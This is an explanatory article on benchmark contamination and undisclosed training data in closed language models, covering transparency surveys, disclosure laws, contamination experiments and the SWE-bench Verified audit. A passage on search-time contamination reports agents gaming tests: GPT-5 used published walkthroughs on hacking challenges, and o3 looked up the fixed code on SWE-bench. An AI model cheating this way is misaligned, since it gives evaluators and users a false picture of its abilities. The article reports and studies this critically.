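# Unknown training data as an objection to capability claims about closed models

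## What closed models withhold and how the objection runs

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, which the companies that build the leading models do not publish. These companies and many scientists who use their models report that the models solve new problems in mathematics, science and programming. Critics object to concluding from these reports that the models reason their way to answers or apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. If the training data included the same problem or a very similar one, a model could give the right answer without doing either, and nobody outside the company can check whether the data included it.

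The objection applies to most models in wide use. A *closed-data model* is one whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, even if they can download the model itself. An *open-data model*, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with published training data that anyone can search. The strongest models of 2026 are all closed-data models.

### Training and benchmarks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code through the model. At each point the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the aim as learning "the patterns and connections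 between words and/or content". Large models can also reproduce some passages nearly word for word, most often those that occur many times in the data.

Post-training comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Developers train the model on answers written by people and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They also use problems whose solutions a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A company that wants better results in competition mathematics can buy or generate thousands of competition problems for this stage. Such material may never have appeared on the web, so a critic who searches the web for a test question and finds nothing learns little about whether it was used in post-training.

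*Exposure* means that training included a test item, a close equivalent, or practice material of the same type. A close equivalent may share no wording with the test item, so it can be hard to find even with access to the training data. *Contamination* is narrower and covers only exposure to test items or their close equivalents. It makes a score a poor guide to how the model performs on unfamiliar problems.

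Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and law (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*). The score is interesting mainly as a sample of what a model can do, just as a twenty-question exam samples a year's course. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmarks should tell us about tasks similar but not identical to their items, so a high score means little without reason to think it predicts performance on those other tasks.

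Exposure removes that reason, and Fodor compares it to coaching for IQ tests. People who practice the components of an IQ test score higher on them, but the test then predicts their performance on other tasks less well. Fodor suggests the effect may be larger in language models because developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than anyone can coach a person. A model can gain points without memorizing any answers or reasoning any better in general, by learning the benchmark's statistical regularities from example problems.

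### What developers disclose

Secrecy about training data is fairly recent. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it named the main datasets and gave each one's share of the training. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company did not say how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. It did acknowledge in that report, as Ananya relates, that GPT-4's training data had included portions of benchmarks such as BIG-bench and DROP, so the worry about exposure had a factual basis from the start. For other benchmarks and later models, outsiders have mostly had to guess. Erik Arakelyan, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told Ananya that only the release of the training datasets could prove or disprove such exposure.

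*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measurement, scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of that fall may reflect stricter marking, since the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and tightened others. Companies averaged 15% on the five questions about the properties of their training data, which covered its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description would let someone else rebuild it. Eight of the thirteen scored zero on these questions.

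Twelve of the thirteen companies published results of capability tests, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with those tests. This bears more directly on the dispute than any other finding in the index, because a developer can measure overlap and publish the figure without releasing any documents. Wan and colleagues say copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about training data in general, but the lawsuits are a weaker explanation for not disclosing overlap.

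Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California has required a "high-level summary" since January 1, 2026, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the EU summary and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Compliance started slowly. According to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an assessment by the European think tank Open Future, OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only very brief descriptions of the data, far less detailed than the template calls for. EU enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and many more summaries have appeared since.

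OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, is a fair example of such summaries. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest band on the form. It names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It lists the types of websites that OpenAI's own crawler visited ("academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories") but names none of them, and it describes data from private third parties as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". OpenAI also used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings, so test questions that people paste into a chat could end up in the training data. It used earlier models to generate synthetic examples for reasoning and coding, among other purposes, and had experienced professionals create data that resembles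 real office work. Each of these three sources could supply practice material for a benchmark, but the entries don't show whether any did, and the form has no field for overlap with benchmarks.

OpenAI's summary is typical. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance with the two laws "broad and vague" at best, and adds that nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers choose which pages to collect. The newest survey is the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list that a research group in Dublin keeps up to date. By early December 2026 the group had found 80 summaries and identified 46 further models that seemed to need one and had none. It grades each summary by a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed for the purpose.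 These are some of the grades, on a scale from A+ to F:

| Model | Developer | Weights downloadable | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | yes | A | A+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | yes | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | no | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | no | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | yes | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | yes | D | F |

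The AI Accountability Lab has copyright holders in mind more than benchmark researchers, so a good grade from it does not certify that a model's scores are free of contamination. The omissions hurt both audiences. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl without stating which edition they used, although the archive changes with each new collection, and that no developer lists the specific websites it crawls. The lab's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's summary for that model, again found no individual dataset described except Common Crawl. Anthropic's own account, in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, gives only categories: public web pages, work by paid contractors, conversations of users who opted in, and data that the company generated itself.

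People often call a model "open" if anyone can download its weights, as with models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, but its training data can still be undisclosed. No known method recovers the list of training texts from the weights. Researchers can sometimes prompt a model into reciting a passage, which shows that the passage was in the data, but a failed attempt shows very little. Companies that release weights also don't tend to be more open about data. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30 points, below the mean for all thirteen companies. Downloadable weights let researchers run experiments that a company's paid service does not allow, but DeepSeek-V4's training data is closed, as is GPT-6 Astra's.

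### Existence claims, origin claims and the argument

A report that a model has solved a hard problem may contain two different claims. An *existence claim* is that a system can produce a certain result, such as a working program, a valid proof or a score of 90% on a test. Anyone can settle it by running the program, checking the proof or marking the answers, without knowing what the training data contained. An *origin claim* is that the result came from reasoning or generalization rather than from similar training material, though the result may look the same either way.

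For many purposes an existence claim is enough. A company that needs a bug fixed has no reason to care whether the fix came from an old forum post. But people usually infer from a benchmark score that the model will do about as well on problems nobody has written yet, and that inference depends on an origin claim. So does the claim that an ability is emergent, if "emergent" means that the ability appeared without training for it.

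The critics' argument is aimed at origin claims and has three premises.

1. A result supports an origin claim only if the material was new to the model.
2. Only the training data could show that the material was new.
3. The developer withholds the training data.

From these it follows that the origin claim is unsupported.

A model might reason its way through a problem it had already seen, just as a student can derive a theorem afresh after reading the textbook proof. But its success would not be evidence of reasoning, since recall would have produced the same result. The strength of the first premise depends on what counts as exposure. If practice problems of the same general type count, then almost no human exam result would support a claim of reasoning either, and critics who use this standard need to explain why it should apply only to models. If only test items and their close equivalents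 count, the premise is hard to dispute.

The surveys confirm the third premise for nearly every leading model. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, where the word "only" is too strong. Searching the data would be the most direct way to establish novelty, but other facts are relevant too. A question that its author first wrote down last week cannot itself have been in data that a company collected last year, whatever else that data contained. How much such indirect evidence can establish is an empirical question, but the argument as stated assumes the answer.

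A claim can also be unsupported without being false. A critic who moves from "the company has not shown that the model reasoned" to "the model merely recalled the answer" has also made a claim about the answer's origin, and that claim is equally unsupported when nobody can tell whether the model had seen the problem.

### The objection in numbers

A small calculation shows how much damage hidden data does. Let *q* be the share of a test's items to which the model had exposure. Let *a* be its accuracy on those items, and let *g* be its accuracy on the rest if it can only recall, so that *g* reflects lucky guesses and rough resemblances. A model that only recalls should then score

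*qa* + (1 − *q*)*g*.

This example assumes that *a* = 0.9, *g* = 0.1, and a model that truly reasons would also get 90% of the items right, whether or not they were exposed. The probability of a correct answer under reasoning, divided by its probability under recall, measures how strongly one correct answer favors reasoning. The last column of the table gives the probability of reasoning after one correct answer, assuming even odds beforehand.

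| Share of items with exposure (*q*) | Score that recall predicts | Ratio in favor of reasoning | Probability of reasoning, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The answer is strong evidence at *q* = 0 and worthless at *q* = 1, where both hypotheses predict it equally well. Because the training data is hidden, outsiders do not know which row applies. Exposure to just a quarter of the items cuts the ratio from 9 to 3. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives *g* = 0.25, and the ratio can never rise above 3.6. For a long proof or a large program, *g* is close to zero, so a success on truly new material would be strong evidence, and the dispute is entirely about *q*.

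Judging by the table, the critics' conclusion also seems slightly too strong. Someone who has no idea of *q*, and whose guesses average one half, should treat a single correct answer as favoring reasoning by 1.8 to 1, which is weak support but more than none. To call the claim "unsupported", a critic has to think that *q* is close to 1, and this takes an argument about the test in question, for instance that it had been on the web for years. People who take scores at face value assume that *q* is close to 0, usually without saying so.

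A long test does not overcome the problem, because benchmark items are not independent. Ten correct answers at 1.8 to 1 each would multiply to about 357 to 1, and a benchmark may have thousands of items, but the multiplication is valid only if exposure to one item has no bearing on exposure to the next. Benchmarks are published as a single file, so a crawler that picks up the file picks up every item. A developer that commissions practice problems in the style of a benchmark likewise prepares the model for all of it. Even without exposure, the items resemble one another. Fodor cites an analysis in which different models' results on items from the same benchmark were highly correlated, partly because the items were similar in meaning.

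Suppose, as an extreme case, that the training data contained either the whole test or none of it, with equal probability. One correct answer then favors reasoning over recall by 1.8 to 1. Ten correct answers favor it by only 2 to 1, compared with 357 to 1 if the items were independent. Getting 900 of 1,000 items right also gives 2 to 1, because a model that relied on recall and had seen the test would get 900 right too. In general, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the probability that the model saw the whole test. If that probability is one in twenty, the limit is 20 to 1, however long the test is.

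More items of the same kind therefore cannot make up for ignorance about exposure. The ceiling rises only with evidence about exposure, or with tasks on which recall and reasoning would produce different results. The calculation oversimplifies by setting pure recall against pure reasoning, while a real model may recall one step of a problem and work out the next. The values of *a* and *g* are also only illustrations. But more elaborate versions still depend on *q*.

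### Mossel's appeal to Popper

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Mossel (2026) takes the objection further than most critics do. The June 2026 version of the paper contrasts two accounts of language models, one in which they combine what they have absorbed into new knowledge and one in which they retrieve other people's work and present it without credit, which in science amounts to plagiarism. Which account a lemma or paragraph supports depends on whether someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. Because outsiders cannot inspect that data, Mossel concludes that claims of reasoning fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a statement is scientific only if it can be refuted.

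Mossel describes four pitfalls. First, when the training data is private, there is no way to establish that a reported discovery was absent from it. Mossel adds that even with full access, a search could miss an earlier version of the result, which might be in the data in another formulation or language. Second, companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Third, without a full transcript of the exchange between scientist and model, readers cannot tell how much the scientist supplied. A single transcript may not be enough, because many products carry summaries from one conversation to the next. Fourth, failed attempts go unreported, as do the results that the same people could have reached without AI in the same time.

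Mossel proposes that anyone who attributes a discovery to an AI system should make four things public: the code that trained the model, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the complete log of prompts and responses. Mossel considers the data perhaps the most important of these and the log the easiest to provide. Mossel says that no major commercial model meets the demand for data, with the notable exception of IBM's Granite family. Wan and colleagues also gave IBM full marks for its disclosures about Granite 3.3's data, although even IBM earned no point for overlap with tests. The AI Accountability Lab could find no summary under the EU law for the newer Granite 4.0 H, 4.1 and 4.2. This does not show that IBM has stopped sharing its data, but it does mean that disclosure for one version can't be assumed to continue in the next.

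The pitfalls are real, but only the first depends on hidden training data. Frozen model versions would deal with the second, and scientists can already publish transcripts and failed attempts without anyone's permission. The appeal to Popper is weaker. His criterion asks whether some possible observation would contradict a statement. Suppose a company claims that its model found a new proof by reasoning. A 1987 paper containing the same proof would refute the claim of novelty and count heavily against the claim of reasoning, and anyone with access to a library can look for such a paper. But outsiders cannot show that the training data contained no such source. Hidden data therefore blocks confirmation much more than refutation, and Popper thought science had to do without conclusive confirmation anyway.

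Mossel's own text also implies that claims of reasoning can be refuted without access to the training data. It cites an experiment in which models did much worse on familiar school mathematics problems after researchers changed the names and numbers, and treats the result as evidence of retrieval rather than reasoning. Mossel also suggests comparing how models do on older and on newly derived knowledge, which an outsider could test.

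The remaining charge is that hidden data makes the tests less severe. Passing a test supports a claim if the claim would probably have failed the test were it false. On a benchmark that may have been in the training data, a model that only recalls would probably pass too. This is the 1-to-1 row of the table. It is a serious defect, but it makes the claim hard to test, not untestable. Popper's criterion is also a problem for the critics. The hypothesis that *something* similar must have been in the data can explain any success, as long as nobody can search the data and nobody says how similar is similar enough. To meet Popper's standard, a critic has to state in advance which result would count against recall.

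Mossel's paper can also be read as a claim about who has to search the training data, and its argument is stronger on that reading. The developer asserts something surprising, profits if people believe it, and is the only party able to search the data, so it seems fair to expect the developer to do so. Without handing over the collection that Mossel asks for, the developer could publish a measured overlap or let an outside auditor run the search, though in either case a simple search would miss rephrased or translated equivalents.

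The case is different when the claim comes from a scientist outside the company. A mathematician who obtains a proof from a closed-data model can publish the transcript, search the literature and ask colleagues whether they know the argument, but cannot release data that the company never shared. Mossel advises at least searching the literature, and warns that models tend to report that they could not find a result and that users then declare it new. Under the full list of demands, the mathematician's origin claim would fail however strong the rest of the evidence was, whether the problem was a well-known exercise or one that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A rule that gives both cases the same verdict does not weigh the available evidence. A burden of proof determines who should produce evidence and what to assume in the meantime, but it does not determine how much the existing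 evidence is worth.

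## How exposure to similar material raises scores

Test material can reach a model by several routes. The training data may contain a word-for-word copy of a test item and its answer, or an item that poses the same problem in other words. A model that can search the web may also find the answer during the test, even if its training data contained neither. These routes raise scores by different amounts, and developers' filters block only some of them.

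### Copies of test items

Benchmarks get into training data mainly when researchers post them on the web and crawlers copy them. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) that many benchmark authors also build their questions from public text, such as Wikipedia articles. A model may therefore have been trained on the source of a question but not on the question itself.

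The gain in score depends on how many copies of a question are in the training data and how long the answer is. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, into the training data of small models. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, correctly answered 52% of the questions that were not in its training data, 68% of those that appeared four times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

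A full solution is harder to memorize than a multiple-choice answer. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition problems, into the training text of models that had to write out their solutions. Ten copies made little difference, while about 100 pushed scores to the ceiling. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers sent scores back to almost zero, so the models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. But these models were tiny, with at most 344 million weights, and could solve practically none of the problems without the copies. A larger model has more skill to build on and might learn more from the same copies.

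Developers miss some word-for-word copies of test questions that a filter ought to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, which uses problems with checkable answers. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score as a measure of its ability, and has since fixed the error. The score rose by a fairly modest amount during that stage, from 28.4% to 32.9%. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the stage before, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies. Outsiders could discover the copies only because Olmo 3's training data is public.

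### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Outsiders studying a closed-data model have to look for signs of exposure in its output. The best-known example concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its repair. The original repairs are all on the web.

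OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of contamination. To test for contamination, OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 received the problem's ID, description, original fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out information about the problem from the model being tested. It could change its approach after each reply or write the opening words of the next one. A separate model rated how much specific information each reply contained, and the strongest cases were checked again to see whether GPT-5 had given too much away.

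All three models reproduced details of some problems, though the published examples are not equally convincing. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the exact repair, a check that stops early if the username or password is missing. A good programmer could have guessed much of this from the fragment. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and the lines of code under it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The repair deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code, and a model taking the test would see them anyway. Gemini 3 Flash's reply is harder to explain without prior exposure to the problem. Given only a problem's ID, it produced details of the description, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

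OpenAI first noticed the problem in ordinary test runs, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. If that is right, the model needed only documentation that many Django programmers have read, not a copy of the benchmark.

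The audit shows that the models had seen at least some of the problems or their solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, or how well the models did on the rest. It says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives no figure. OpenAI could have checked its own model, GPT-5.2, more directly by searching its training data for the problems, but it reports no such search.

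Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved reliably, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of these tests reject correct repairs. Such faults lower scores, while contamination raises them, so nobody can tell from the audit whether a given score was too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete fix reproduced word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation, citing broken tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken, for instance because a test requires something that the description leaves out.

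### The same problem in other words

A *semantic duplicate* is a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value. Spiesberger and colleagues found a code fragment in Olmo 3's training data that does this, with a comment in Chinese above it. A model that has learned the fragment can solve the exercise, even though the two share hardly any wording.

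To find such pairs, the researchers computed an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they retrieved the training texts with the closest embeddings. One language model then judged whether each retrieved text posed the same problem as the test item, and a stronger model rechecked the matches. The researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the post-training data of its Instruct version. They found duplicates for every MBPP item and for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

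The 100% finding for MBPP is probably sound, even though the first judge wrongly accepted about 5% of the MBPP pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 unrelated candidates per item, that error rate would produce at least one false match for 99% of items. But about 40% of the closest MBPP candidates counted as duplicates, far more than such errors could explain, and the second judge removed some of the mistakes. For CodeForces, the first judge's errors were mostly missed duplicates, so the 76% figure may be too low.

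The breadth of the definition of a duplicate matters more. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only a solution method. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of neighboring numbers in a list. Counting each zero as 1 and each one as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but many teachers would call noticing this a small piece of reasoning.

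### What developers' filters catch

In *decontamination*, a developer removes test items from training data. Nearly all published methods do this by comparing strings of text. A common one deletes any training text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test item. Suppose the item is "Maria has 24 apples and gives 9 of them to her brother. How many apples does she have left?" The filter would catch a copy that changed only the name, since 18 consecutive words would still match. It would miss a translation, or a paraphrase such as "Maria owned 24 apples before handing 9 to a brother. What number remains?", where the longest match is two words.

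OpenAI's check for GPT-4 was a variant of this. It stripped out spaces and symbols, picked three stretches of 50 characters at random from each test item and looked for them in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues reconstructed several developers' methods and applied them to the duplicates they had found:

| Published method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
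| GPT-3 (13 consecutive words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data by string matching. The same filters would catch more in raw web text, but they still miss almost everything that a reader would recognize as the same exercise in different words. Among the developers surveyed, only Google mentions a filter based on meaning, for Gemini 2.5, and it does not describe how the filter works.

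A filter strict enough to remove every duplicate of MBPP, in the broad sense, would also delete much of a developer's introductory programming material, including the material from which a model could properly learn to program.

### What practice with duplicates does to a score

Finding duplicates does not show that they raised a model's score. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both. They also tested it on a control benchmark from roughly the same field. If the training had improved the model's reasoning in general, the control score should have risen too. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results for the most effective kind of semantic duplicate where the researchers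 tried several.

| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Before | After, duplicated half | After, other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
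| MBPP | semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries in which the model has to pick the culprit, and the semantic duplicates were new stories with similar logical structure. Training on the duplicates raised accuracy by as much as 22 percentage points, and by the same amount on stories with and without duplicates. Memorized answers cannot explain the gain on stories without duplicates. The model had learned how this kind of mystery works, partly from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Solutions by a weaker model produced a smaller gain. Training on texts that resembled the MuSR items only in their embeddings barely changed the score.

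The researchers call this pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that scores rise on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The effect varies widely. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic hardly helped, and one version lowered accuracy by almost nine points.

A second experiment used fewer duplicates. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 stories to a set of 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 stories than they did after training on clean examples. The effect on those stories was not clearly different when the researchers used exact copies at the same rate.

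This dose may be less realistic than the researchers claim. They duplicated all 125 stories at once, so MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, although the researchers had found none in Olmo 3's own post-training data. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of its gain after ten came from a decline in the comparison model, which was trained on clean data. The setup is more like a developer deliberately training on a test's task type, without using its items, than like one picking up stray duplicates.

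Calling the effect "shallow" depends entirely on the controls, which are weak. The control for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%, so there was little chance of seeing an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a well-matched control, and there semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, which suggests a broader gain in programming skill. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged control scores are only weak evidence against transfer. Their data clearly show that training on half a benchmark can raise the score on the other half, but are much weaker evidence that the benefit is limited to that benchmark.

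Exposure to similar material undermines the usual way of estimating inflation. Developers who have published estimates have generally compared a model's score on items that overlap with its training data to its score on items that do not. Meta estimated in this way that overlap had raised Llama 3's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by as much as 14 points. On MuSR after finetuning, the two scores were 87.5% and 87.9%, so this method would show no inflation, although practice had raised the score by 22 points. The earlier calculation made a similar simplification, because practice can raise *g*, the accuracy on items without exposure, as well as *a*.

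### Answers found during the test

Many benchmarks now test agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own and use tools such as a web browser. An agent may find the answers while it works. Filtering the training data can't prevent this, and it can happen even on a test that is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own tests for such cases and published the results in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 used published walkthroughs to solve challenges in three instances, and o3 did so in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code that contained the fix. Successful cheating seemed fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though its search tool may have missed cases.

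Older question sets leak far more than newer ones. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an Alibaba research agent on six medical benchmarks. The agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an early benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, and for about 1% in MedXpertQA, a newer one. Agents usually adopt an answer they find, and on the three oldest benchmarks this one was right at least 95% of the time after opening such a page. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another early benchmark.

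Wang and colleagues estimate that these leaks raise a score by up to 4 points. The 4-point estimate comes from only 149 questions and assumes that the questions that led the agent to benchmark pages were as hard as the others. That assumption looks doubtful, because on MedQA the agent did worse on those questions (88% against 93%).

Evaluators can deal with this route without the developer's help. The record of a test run lists every page the agent opened, so they can discard the affected answers. They can also block the sites or cut off web access.

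### Whether models forget what they have seen

Developers can reply that they filter their data, and that the few copies they miss have little effect because training continues for trillions of tokens afterward. An experiment supports the second claim. Bordt and colleagues showed a model with 124 million weights some benchmark questions up to 144 times early in its training, then continued training it on fresh text, about 100 tokens for every weight. At the end, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen.

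The same tendency appeared in a larger model. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a standard feature of training. At every step the algorithm shrinks all the weights slightly, multiplying them by 1 − *γλ*, where *γ* is the size of the training step and *λ* is a constant that the developer chooses. What the model learned at one step therefore shrinks at every later step, and the fraction that directly survives is the product of all the later factors:

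(1 − *γ*₁*λ*)(1 − *γ*₂*λ*) … (1 − *γ*ₙ*λ*).

With *γ* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what remains, so about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot even faster. The formula requires only the training settings, so Bordt and colleagues could apply it to models too large for them to train. They estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data. For Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, they estimated the first 10%, and the formula doesn't show that it forgot any of the other 90%.

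More worryingly for developers, the same study found that models retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, which is how a popular benchmark would probably appear in web data. A model trained repeatedly on the same text never forgot completely. Larger models also gained more from each copy. When all models trained on the same amount of text, four copies added 5 points for a model with 124 million weights and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

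*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) narrows the claim. It repeats the forgetting experiment with much the same outcome, except that the effect of 144 copies stayed statistically significant to the end.

Exposure to test items can have an effect that disappears from scores during pretraining and returns after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of a school mathematics test set (GSM8K) and a programming test set (MBPP) into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end of pretraining, models with and without the copies scored about the same. After both groups received identical post-training with no test items in it, a gap reappeared, of more than 2 points in nearly every case and up to 4.

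When post-training used worked solutions, the models trained on the copies did better only on the two test sets that had leaked. When it used reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so part of their advantage was real skill. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so gaps of 2 to 4 points call for some caution.

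All these experiments on forgetting put exact copies into pretraining data. Post-training comes last, when little or no training remains that could make the model forget, and the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were in its final training stage. Practice material also differs from a stray copy because each similar exercise refreshes the same skill. Forgetting is therefore a fair answer to the worry that a benchmark file slipped into a web crawl years ago, but a poor one to the worry that a developer trained on thousands of similar problems last month.

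### What a developer could disclose without releasing the data

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every score on a public benchmark should come with a figure for overlap with the training data, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. Of the 30 developers they examined, nine gave enough information about overlap, four by releasing their data and five by publishing an analysis. One of the five, the company Writer, ran the researchers' script over its private data at their request and reported some overlap for 13 of 27 test sets. Outsiders can thus choose how to search for overlap even when the data stays private. The 2025 transparency index showed that the practice did not spread.

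An overlap figure depends on the search method used. String matching would have found almost no overlap between Olmo 3's data and MBPP. A search by meaning would find much more, and for post-training data it need not take much computing. Spiesberger and colleagues processed about 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight graphics processors, and the post-training data they searched was less than 5 gigabytes. The leading companies probably have far more such data, but they also have far more computers. They could report exact copies, reworded problems and problems with the same solution method separately, so that readers could apply their own standard of exposure.

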